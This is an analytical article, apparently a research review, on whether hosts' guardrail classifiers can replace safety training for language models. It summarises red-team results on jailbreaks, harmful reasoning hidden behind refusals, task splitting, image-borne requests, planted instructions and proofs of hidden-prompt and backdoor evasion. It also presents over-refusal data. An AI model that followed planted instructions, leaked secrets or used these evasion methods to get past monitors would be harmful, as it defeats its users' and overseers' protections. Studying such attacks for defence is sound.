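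The classifiers made no measurable difference on general harmful requests. Anthropic's system card for the first pair covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 3.06% of requests with its classifiers active, and Mythos 5 did so for 2.91% without them, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers don't cover most of these areas, so the model's own training must have produced nearly all of the refusals. The standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat application had a larger effect than the classifiers, cutting Fable's rate to 1.49%.

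The classifiers provided nearly all the protection against cyberattacks. One benchmark asks a model to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Without safeguards, the model could exploit more than half of them to run code of its choice. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The model's training had not supplied these refusals, presumably because Anthropic wanted its approved partners to keep the ability. However, the classifiers took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, and the system card does not report how much of an exploit the model had built by then. The benchmark also does not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

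To test evasion of its safeguards, Anthropic built an AI agent that attacks the service for up to 400 turns and can backtrack and retry after a block. The agent completed 5% of mostly simple cyber tasks through Fable 5, compared with 57% through Opus 4.8 and 73% through Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. This is one of the few tests of a guarded service against an adaptive attacker, but it compares different models. The system card gives no figure for the same agent attacking Mythos 5, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of the classifiers.

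One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single requests about cyberattacks, and none worked. But UK AISI's testers developed a jailbreak for single cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably complete a long one. UK AISI stressed that these were interim results from a short test. The results still suggest that testing with a fixed list of public jailbreaks can make even a very strong guardrail look better than it is.

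Events after the release show how quickly a host can repair a guardrail. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The US government then imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, 18 days later, the company had trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

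In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, so the Fable 5 results are better evidence of what guardrails can achieve than of what a typical host provides.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the results where the same model ran with and without a guardrail. It shows HarmBench safety scores as rates of harmful answers, and the miss rates are again calculated from the two published figures.

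| Model and guardrail | Source | Test | Harmful answers, off | Harmful answers, on | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, DeepSeek's filter | *DeepSeek-R1* | Plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 34% |
| R1, DeepSeek's filter | *DeepSeek-R1* | Fixed jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 5% |
| R1, DeepSeek's filter | *DeepSeek-R1* | HarmBench | 65.0% | 10.7% | 16% |
| V3, DeepSeek's filter | *DeepSeek-R1* | Plain questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 30% |
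| V3, DeepSeek's filter | *DeepSeek-R1* | Fixed jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 6% |
| V3, DeepSeek's filter | *DeepSeek-R1* | HarmBench | 33.0% | 4.0% | 12% |
| R1, Azure's filters | AppSOC | Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5.0% | 13% |
| R1, Azure's filters | AppSOC | Malware | 96.7% | 93.8% | 97% |
| InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, WildGuard | Zhang and colleagues | Disguised requests | 39–60% | 25–48% | 61–84% |
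| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Constitutional Classifiers | Sharma and colleagues | New jailbreaks, chemical weapons | 86% | 4.4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier classifiers | Sharma and colleagues | Prompts written to beat the classifiers | 14% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 (off) and Fable 5 (on) | Anthropic | General harmful requests | 2.9% | 3.1% | No measurable effect |
| Mythos 5 (off) and Fable 5 (on) | Anthropic | Building browser exploits | Succeeded on more than half of the flaws | 407 of 410 attempts flagged | Not comparable |

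The weak model in the earlier illustration needed a guardrail that missed no more than 8.5%, so miss rates of 4% to 6% are low enough for it. These rates all come from companies testing their own guardrails. Only one row involves attackers who had adapted to the guardrail. They wrote prompts to beat the classifiers, but the test covered a closed model and a narrow set of weapons questions.

The most important missing test is an independent, adaptive test of a current open-weight model on a commercial host. R1 and V3 are the only open-weight models in the table that ran behind a company's own filters, and DeepSeek has since replaced both. Comparable figures for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would be more useful to anyone choosing a host today. Testers could get the results without guardrails by running the public weights themselves, so they would need only the host's permission to attack its service.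 It would also help to test a model with no safety training behind classifiers as strong as Anthropic's. Sharma and colleagues had both such a model and such classifiers, but published results only for each separately.

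## Harm that a guardrail cannot catch

The case for replacing safety training with a guardrail assumes that all use of the model passes through the guardrail, that the guardrail checks every channel that can carry harmful content, and that harm is recognisable in what it checks. All three assumptions fail in real services. Better engineering can extend the guardrail to most of the unchecked channels. But it cannot make the guardrail cover copies of the model that run elsewhere, and even a perfect classifier could not distinguish a security researcher from a criminal who sends the same request.

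### Copies and services outside the guardrail

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the host's guardrail without any effort, because the download does not include it. They would have to do some work to remove refusals trained into the model.

Self-hosting a large model takes money and skill. CAISI used cloud servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips even to run a compressed version of GLM-5.2. Few people own such hardware, so guardrails on the large hosts probably still stop a good deal of casual misuse, but they do much less to stop a criminal group that can rent the same chips.

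All use of a new model can sometimes pass through one guardrail for a short period before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Between those dates, checks on Moonshot's service could in principle have covered every user. Once a model's weights are public, each host's guardrail can cover only the use that passes through that host's service.

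Someone blocked by one host can also try another. In the study that Ubicloud commissioned, Superagent sent requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 through their developers' services and to Nemotron 3 Ultra through the American host Together.ai. Each model received 660 harmful requests and jailbreaks in the fixed tests. Ubicloud mentions only three prompts that a host blocked, all sent to Kimi. The hosts may have blocked others with what looked like ordinary refusals, but they do not seem to have filtered much.

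Customers who relax or switch off a filter create a similar gap inside the host's own service. This gap is the easiest of the three to close because the host can set minimum controls that no customer can weaken, though whether it does so is mostly a commercial decision. Closing the gap between hosts would require all of them to adopt such controls, and no host can close the gap that downloading creates.

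### Images and written-out reasoning

A guardrail can also miss harmful content that does pass through the host, if the content arrives in a form it does not check. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sending 100 harmful requests, each once as text and once as an image of the same words accompanied by harmless placeholder text. They did not disguise the wording in either version.

| Guard model | Accepts images | Blocked as text | Blocked as images |
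|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Yes | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The two text-only guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images, half of them chosen because they look suspicious. Both guards could separate harmful from harmless requests in text, but they let all 300 images through because the images never reached the guard models. A more accurate text classifier would therefore have done no better.

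Qwen3-VL-8B, the model behind the guards in this test, gave harmful answers to only 6% of the image requests with no guard, so a host serving it might never notice the gap. Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to about 60% of the image requests, with or without a text-only guard. GuardReasoner cut that rate to 2%.

A host can therefore close this gap by using a guard model that accepts images, though Zhang and colleagues note that wider coverage also blocks more harmless requests. Their images contained plainly written words, so the result does not show how well the guard would recognise harm in a photograph or diagram. A host also has to repeat the work for every new kind of input a model accepts, such as audio or files.

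There is a similar gap on the output side, where harmful content can appear in a model's written-out reasoning even when its answer is a refusal. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks in Superagent's fixed tests, which graded only the visible answer. In the adaptive round, the testers got it to work through a forbidden chemical synthesis in technical detail in its reasoning while refusing the request in its answer. The same thing happened when they repeated the test. Claude Opus 4.8 had one partial failure of this kind, in which the answer was a short refusal but the reasoning named a high explosive and a way to make it.

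Reasoning can leak secrets too. Superagent gave DeepSeek V4 Pro standing instructions that contained a made-up password and forbade the model to reveal it in the final answer. The final answer was a harmless status message, but the reasoning returned through the same API contained the whole password. Strictly speaking, this did not break the rule, which covered only the final answer. Superagent argues that real operators write their rules this way. Eleven of Superagent's 12 adaptive attempts to extract protected information from DeepSeek succeeded.

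Ordinary engineering can fix most of this. A host can withhold the reasoning or check it the same way it checks the answer, as Ubicloud recommends. Checking the reasoning takes more computation because it is often much longer than the answer. Searching everything the service returns for the exact password would have caught the DeepSeek leak, but it would miss a reworded or encoded version.

### Why checking more text can backfire

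Adding text to what a guard model checks can make its verdict worse. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared five guard models' verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia passages added to each question.

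When the guard models judged questions, their verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases. When the models judged answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. She et al. checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

A guard model's stability could also depend on whether it was checking questions or answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five models on questions but the least stable on answers, so a host should test a guard model on whichever it will check. She and colleagues tried making the models reason for longer and telling them to expect extra documents, but neither helped much.

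A host can avoid the problem by checking only the user's question, as AWS allows, but then nothing checks the documents for planted instructions. Checking the question and the documents separately might avoid both problems, though it requires a second check and would still miss harm that arises only when the two are combined. She et al. did not list this approach among their fixes.

### Tasks split into innocent parts

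Some harmful projects consist entirely of parts that look harmless. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call requests for such parts "mosaic prompts". They write a harmful result *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where each *e* is a harmless part and *S* is the structure that combines them. Their main example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The functions that make it up also have ordinary uses, and a user can ask for each one in a separate conversation. A guardrail that checks one exchange at a time can judge every part correctly and still fail to prevent the result.

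But the user has to supply the structure, which Glukhov and colleagues concede limits the attack. In the extreme case, a user who asks the model for single letters must already know the text they spell, so the model gives no help. Splitting a task therefore helps people who understand it and want the labour done more than it helps novices, who often lack the structure. But a novice may be able to get the structure from the model too, or from a weaker model running without a guardrail.

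Hosts can partly address the splitting of a task within a single exchange. Anthropic's second-generation classifier evaluates the answer together with the prompt for this reason. Splitting a task between conversations is harder to detect, because no single check receives all the parts.

### Exploit development without stated malice

A request can also be complete and still not reveal whether it is harmful. Exploits, for example, are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Security companies build them to find out how serious a flaw is, and criminals build the same programs to break in.

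GLM-5.2 never refused the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI took from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. GLM-5.2 did refuse most requests that stated a malicious purpose, so its refusals seem to depend heavily on how people describe the work.

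UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The harm this allows depends on how good the model is at these tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
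| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test does not show that it could break into a well-defended company.

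Neither evaluation measured how much protection a host's guardrail could add. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without one, and the joint assessment does not list which safeguards were active for Kimi K3. The best evidence that a guardrail can detect this work comes from Anthropic, whose classifiers flagged nearly every attempt by Claude Fable 5 on the same 41 flaws, but took 27 turns on average to do so.

Better classifiers could make that detection faster, but they could not determine the purpose, because an honest researcher and a criminal can send identical messages and receive identical code. The host has to block both, serve both or check who the customer is. Safety training has the same limit, since the model receives the same text as the guardrail. This gap adds to the residual risk but does not make a guardrail a worse choice than training. If anything, the host is better placed to distinguish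 the two customers, because it can verify a customer's identity, which a model usually cannot do.

### Tracking conversations and accounts

Glukhov and colleagues argue that hosts should treat misuse as a computer-security problem and manage it with user monitoring and access controls as well as classifiers. Monitoring an account could reveal a task split across several requests, because the host handles all of them.

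Even a weak filter can become useful when a host adds up its results. If a filter flags each request with probability *p*, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker splits a harmful project into separate requests, and the filter flags 5% of them, compared with 1% of an ordinary programmer's requests. After 40 requests each, the chance of at least one flag is 87% for the attacker and 33% for the programmer. If the host waits for three flags before it acts, it wrongly acts against fewer than 1% of these programmers but catches only about 32% of the attackers. These figures assume that the flags are independent, which they may not be on a real account.

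The calculation also assumes that requests for the harmful project look slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones. If each part looks ordinary, counting flags does not help, and the monitor has to detect the combination. Attackers can also split the parts between accounts or hosts, or run some on their own copy of the model. Better monitoring would make split tasks slower and riskier for attackers, but it would not stop them all.

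Published results cover individual conversations better than whole accounts. Microsoft and AWS describe how they monitor accounts but do not give a detection rate. For a single long session, the closest thing to a result is Anthropic's test in which an automated attacker completed only 5% of a set of cyber tasks through Fable 5.

Superagent's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 suggest what Anthropic's safeguards can still miss. Ubicloud reports that six of 60 attacks succeeded, all relying heavily on context, and that single-message attacks mostly failed. One successful attack planted false information over several turns. Another escalated slowly until the model wrote a message designed to steal passwords. The sample is too small to give a reliable success rate, but a check of only the latest message would be worst at catching attacks like these.

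### Planted instructions, false answers and insecure code

A model can harm its user even when the user has asked for nothing harmful. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that someone else has planted there. A model with little training against such attacks is vulnerable to them. Superagent tested for this vulnerability in two ways, and also tried to make the models give answers that were false or unfaithful to their source material.

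| Model | Planted instructions, fixed tests (100 is best) | Planted instructions, successful adaptive attacks | False or unsupported answers, successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 13 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 99.4 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.0 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 15 |

Kimi and Nemotron scored nearly perfectly on the fixed tests but followed most of the instructions the adaptive attacker planted. Open-weight models do not have to be this weak. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack in CAISI's simulated office, which hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI then used a program to tailor attacks to each model, but it tested only one malicious task and one hiding place, so that result is narrower.

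In one of Superagent's examples, the testers took an encyclopedia entry that gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 21,196.18 kilometres and added a fake editor's note "correcting" it to 31,500 kilometres. DeepSeek reported the false figure as fact. A content filter would not block the answer, because it contains no hate, violence or weapons instructions. A check that compares the answer with its source would probably pass it too, since the source now contains the false figure.

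Filters for planted instructions exist, but Azure's filter stopped less than a third of the failures in AppSOC's test of DeepSeek-R1. A better filter could stop more, but it would not do everything a well-trained model can. When Superagent gave Claude a document with hidden instructions, Claude summarised the document, ignored the instructions and warned the user about them. A filter that detects the attack can block the document or remove the suspicious passage. If it misses the attack, only the model's training can protect the user.

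Flawed advice is even harder to filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The plan may read like any other, and whether it does harm depends on who those clients are and what happens when the company acts on it.

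Insecure code presents a similar problem. A customer asks for a login page, and the model writes one that works but lets attackers in. It helps if the host scans code for known types of flaw, but the scanner will miss flaws specific to the customer's own system. The relevant training is whatever makes the model accurate and careful, since training it only to refuse harmful requests would not fix this. A guardrail that can only allow or block code cannot make the model more accurate or careful.

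### Why no filter can judge every program

Glukhov and colleagues argue that some of these limits are mathematical. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Behaves as malware" is such a property, so no filter can correctly classify every program as malware or not.

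The theorem remains valid and relies on no unproven assumption. But it is about computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real machines. They cite the long-standing difficulty of detecting malware as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

The theorem rules out a filter that is always right about code, but it does not rule out one that is right 99% of the time. A filter could also avoid ever passing malware by blocking every program it cannot prove safe, though it would block much legitimate code too.

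Their second argument is about outputs of limited length, so it fits real services better. It makes three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its output using any reversible code that the user specifies.
2. A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.
3. The filter has no information about which codes the user can decode.

Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Some encoding turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, so any permitted text might be an encoded version of a forbidden one. The filter cannot rule this out, so by the second assumption it must forbid the permitted text as well. The filter can therefore be consistent only if it permits everything or forbids everything.

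The proof is valid, but it uses a stricter standard than any real host needs, because it treats every text that could conceivably hide something harmful as though it did. It also applies only to filters that check the output alone. A filter that also receives the prompt might find the user's instructions for encoding the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result would not apply to it. The proof also assumes that the model is skilled enough to carry out the encoding, which was doubtful in 2023, when they expected GPT-4 to make mistakes on complicated transformations. That assumption is probably more realistic now that models can run code, although heavy disguises still made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate in Anthropic's tests.

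Glukhov and colleagues also consider an extreme case, in which the filter permits only two different outputs. A user could still extract forbidden text one bit at a time, provided the model can follow the scheme and no input filter stops it. At eight bits a character, a text of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 answers. An output filter therefore cannot be perfect, but a host that monitors its accounts would have a good chance of noticing so many requests.

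### Hidden messages and time-lock puzzles

Ball and colleagues prove that a host cannot always stop harmful requests by blocking text it cannot read. Coded text usually looks like nonsense, but a harmful request can also hide in a prompt that reads normally.

Language models write by choosing each word partly at random. In the proof, the attacker replaces those random choices with the bits of an encrypted request. Encrypted bits look random, so the resulting prompt follows the same statistical pattern as a harmless one. The model in the proof recovers the bits, decrypts the request and carries it out.

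To keep the filter from doing the same, the main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which one person can create quickly but others can solve only after a long calculation. The puzzle is to compute

*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who lacks the primes has to square the number *t* times in succession, and extra computers do not help. The attacker has the primes and can take a shortcut, by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *t* is large enough, the model has time to solve the puzzle and a faster, cheaper filter does not.

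Ball and colleagues prove five results. Two refer to polynomial-time filters, whose running time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

| Type of filter | Main assumptions | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its weights | For some models, the filter cannot separate harmful prompts from innocent ones |
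| Prompt filter | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist; the attacker and the model share a secret key | The same, for any polynomial-time filter |
| Prompt filter | Public-key encryption exists; the model holds a private key | The same, for any polynomial-time filter |
| Output filter | Time-lock puzzles exist; neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm | For some models and some measures of harm, no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if it runs for longer than the model |
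| Filter that rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark can survive the filter's edits | For some models, harmful prompts still work after rewriting |

### How far these results reach

The results apply only to some models, which is the main limit on what they mean for hosts. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, and they do not claim that GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro works this way. But they argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking flaws become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that cost more than $60 million. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it is not evidence that such a model exists.

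However, someone could build one deliberately. The two results that involve keys in effect describe a backdoor, which a developer or anyone who alters an open-weight model could try to train into the weights. A host that serves modified models from unknown sources has more reason to worry about this than a host that serves a major developer's original release.

Hosts of open-weight models are also in a better position than the main theorem assumes. They have the weights, so they can build a check that uses the model's internal activations, and they can run a filter as powerful as the model if they are willing to pay for it. Ball and colleagues object that a host with a trustworthy filter that capable would have little reason to use the untrusted model. They make the same objection to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' proposal to guard a more powerful agent with a "Scientist AI", a system without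 goals of its own.

DeepSeek's filter suggests an answer to that objection. V3 was useful as a reviewer even though jailbreaks often worked on it when it answered users directly.

The theorem about output filters applies least to the harms that most concern a host. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build if harm is easy to recognise. A weapons recipe has to be clear enough for its reader to follow, so a capable filter that receives it in readable form has a fair chance of recognising it. The theorem better fits the business plan, whose harm becomes clear only after someone acts on it.

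Rewriting prompts can also work in practice, despite the theorem. One defence that Zhang and colleagues tested paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a majority vote on the responses. With InternVL3-8B, it cut the success rate of one kind of disguise from 57% to 2%, but cut another's only from 39% to 30%. A host can gain a lot from such a defence, but success against one disguise may not carry over to others.

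### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles, one-way functions or public-key encryption are secure. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. This does not affect the proofs by Ball and colleagues, who do not list the hypothesis among their assumptions. The new algorithm's running time is still far above polynomial, as the formula in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) shows.

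One-way functions could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in November, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The RSA-based puzzle relies on the more specific assumption that nobody can factor *n* quickly. RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, also depends on factoring being hard (Recht, *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, 2026).

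Recht published his explanation five days before Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so their statement does not show whether the puzzle in the main proof is still secure. If someone could factor *n* quickly, a filter could use the same shortcut as the attacker, and that version of the proof would fail.

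Ball and colleagues also point to newer time-lock puzzles based on a lattice problem called learning with errors. They discuss extending their main theorem to other puzzles, but the construction they work through uses RSA. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the newer US encryption standards, several of which use lattices. The general result could therefore hold even if the original construction failed. Practical gaps such as unread images, split tasks and downloaded weights do not depend on the cryptography.

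### Safety training has no guarantee either

None of these theorems shows that safety training would do better. Glukhov and colleagues cite an earlier result that if a trained model has any chance of producing a harmful output, however small, some prompt exists that makes its expected behaviour as bad as an attacker wants. An attacker may not be able to find that prompt easily, but a host that rejected guardrails because they lack a guarantee would have to reject safety training for the same reason. Whether guardrails can replace safety training depends on which fails more often on the requests that people actually send.

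Training does have an advantage against disguised requests, which the work of Ball and colleagues helps to explain. A model has to work out what such a request means in order to carry it out, and it can then refuse. A guard model has to interpret the request separately, often with less computing power. This may be part of the reason InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B refused more disguised requests than WildGuard blocked when placed in front of them. A check on the model's internal activations, such as Anthropic's probe, could give a host some of the same advantage, because it would use what the model has already worked out.

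## Blocked legitimate use, and retraining the model instead

To fully replace safety training, a guardrail must also block no more legitimate use than the training would. This is hard because a model without that training answers nearly everything the filter misses. The host therefore has to set the filter strictly, and a strict filter blocks more harmless requests. The host could instead add the missing training, but retraining can also make a model refuse too much.

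### Why a compliant model needs a strict filter

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter's scores for harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with the harmful average three standard deviations higher. The table shows this filter at four blocking thresholds in front of two models. Without the filter, one model would answer 94 of the 100 harmful requests and the other would answer 8, matching the NIST figures for DeepSeek and the American models.

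| Share of harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful answers, compliant model | Harmful answers, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 135 | 47 | 4 |
| 20% | about 1,500 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.5% | about 5,200 | 8 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | about 25,000 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

The trained model gives 8 harmful answers without a filter. To get the compliant model down to 8, the host has to block about 5,200 harmless requests, more than 50 for every harmful one it catches. A host with the trained model could use the loosest filter setting and block 135 harmless requests. The last column assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, which is too optimistic. But even if the loosest filter missed all 8 harmful requests that the trained model answers, the service would give no more harmful answers than the compliant model does with about 5,200 harmless requests blocked.

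This hypothetical filter is also better than most real ones. It would catch about 94% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 7% of harmless ones. At the same false positive rate, Qwen Guard caught 47% in the 14-model benchmark described earlier, although that benchmark mostly tested for toxic language.

The table leaves out harmless requests that the trained model refuses, and the refusal rate varies widely between models. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and Llama-3-8B refused 11.12%. Both gave harmful answers to at most 0.3% of the harmful prompts. OR-Bench's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, so both models would refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic. Still, a filter could fairly easily block fewer harmless requests than Llama-3-8B refuses, but matching Qwen-2.5-7B's rate would be hard.

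### How much real filters block

Two of the guard models that Zhang and colleagues tested show the same trade-off. The figures below for harmless requests are inferred from the differences the researchers report between how often the models blocked harmful and harmless requests.

| Guard model | Harmful requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked | Suspicious-looking harmless requests blocked |
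|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A host whose model complies with harmful requests needs a filter that catches about as many of them as WildGuard does, but few customers would tolerate a service that blocks one in eight ordinary requests.

Llama Guard also had a low false positive rate in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted prompts. It blocked 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench (2.2%). Even at 1.4%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block about 14,000 of them. Two other filters tested blocked 0.2% or less, which *HE-Guardrail* attributes to more permissive rules, not better detection.

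A host can't safely rely on a false positive rate from someone else's test. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares 18 guard models and finds that Google's ShieldGemma models flag safe content much more often than they miss unsafe content. In the 14-model benchmark, ShieldGemma missed unsafe content more often than it flagged safe content.

Monitors that read a model's internal activations also block legitimate requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares them with the models' own refusals at the same false alarm rate and finds little or no advantage. One monitor did better when its threshold was set using harmless prompts that sound alarming, but at that threshold it flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the models refused only 4% of them. So good training may catch about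 as many harmful requests as a monitor does for the same amount of over-blocking. The tested models already refuse harmful requests, though, so a monitor could still add a lot to a model that doesn't.

### Rejections under DeepSeek's filter

The test in which DeepSeek's filter sharply reduced unsafe answers also recorded how often each service refused. *DeepSeek-R1* counts an answer as rejected if the model gives an irrelevant refusal or the system returns a mechanical one. A safe answer engages with the question and gives suitable warnings. The safe shares in the table are 100% minus the unsafe and rejected shares.

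| Service | Rejected, plain questions | Safe answer, plain questions | Rejected, jailbreaks | Safe answer, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, filter off | 5.6% | 69.2% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1, filter on | 27.3% | 64.2% | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| V3, filter off | 8.1% | 74.3% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| V3, filter on | 25.4% | 69.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6% | 85.7% | 21.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 60.9% | 57.3% | 12.3% |
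| OpenAI o1 | 50.4% | 40.6% | 79.8% | 8.1% |

With the filter on, R1's rejection rate rose nearly fivefold on plain questions and from almost zero to 87.3% under jailbreaks. Most of the added rejections replaced unsafe answers. On plain questions, the rate rose by 21.7 percentage points, of which 16.7 came from blocking unsafe answers and 5 from blocking safe ones. The filter blocked about 7% of R1's safe answers to these questions. Under jailbreaks, R1 gave very few safe answers for the filter to block.

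All of these questions concerned risky subjects, so the figures don't measure how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations. A keyword list that sends only some messages for review probably keeps such interruptions rare.

The larger problem is that the filter can block an unsafe answer but cannot replace it with a good one. On plain questions, Claude gave a safe answer 86% of the time, while filtered R1 did so only 64% of the time, although their unsafe rates were similar. The difference is clearest for ethical questions, which cover family duties, marriage, school bullying and conduct at work. The filter raised R1's rejection rate on these questions from 0.6% to 13.1%. Claude rejected only 0.6% of them and gave unsafe answers at almost the same rate as filtered R1.

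DeepSeek prefers a safe answer to a rejection because the answer can warn the user about risks. This matters most when the user is the one in danger. Someone who writes about self-harm may need to know where to find help, and a standard error message does not include that information.

R1 behind its filter therefore blocks too much legitimate use when compared with Claude, but it does much better than o1, which rejected half of the plain questions. DeepSeek presumes that strict outer filters caused many of o1's rejections, so o1 may be a poor example of what training alone does.

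### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a closed and well-trained model, but its classifiers show how much legitimate use a company may give up for a low miss rate. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure counts whole sessions and includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. The average also includes many people who never ask about biology or security, so the rate is much higher for those who do.

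Much of the over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger than for any earlier model. The margin helps against jailbreaks because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless work.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August cut these interruptions by about 85%. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which took several weeks. The company reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't publish a miss rate. Even after the update, Fable 5 passed queries about virology,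 toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for professional research.

Passing a flagged request to another model is less disruptive than refusing it. A platform that hosts open-weight models could send flagged requests to a model with better safety training, which might answer the harmless ones and decline the rest. The platform would pay for the second model only when the filter flagged a request.

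Anthropic also tried hiding a set of safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false positives. It later made these safeguards visible and called its choice to hide them "the wrong tradeoff". A host that hid its filters might block fewer legitimate requests, but its customers could not tell whether a poor answer came from the model or from a filter.

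### The Hugging Face incident

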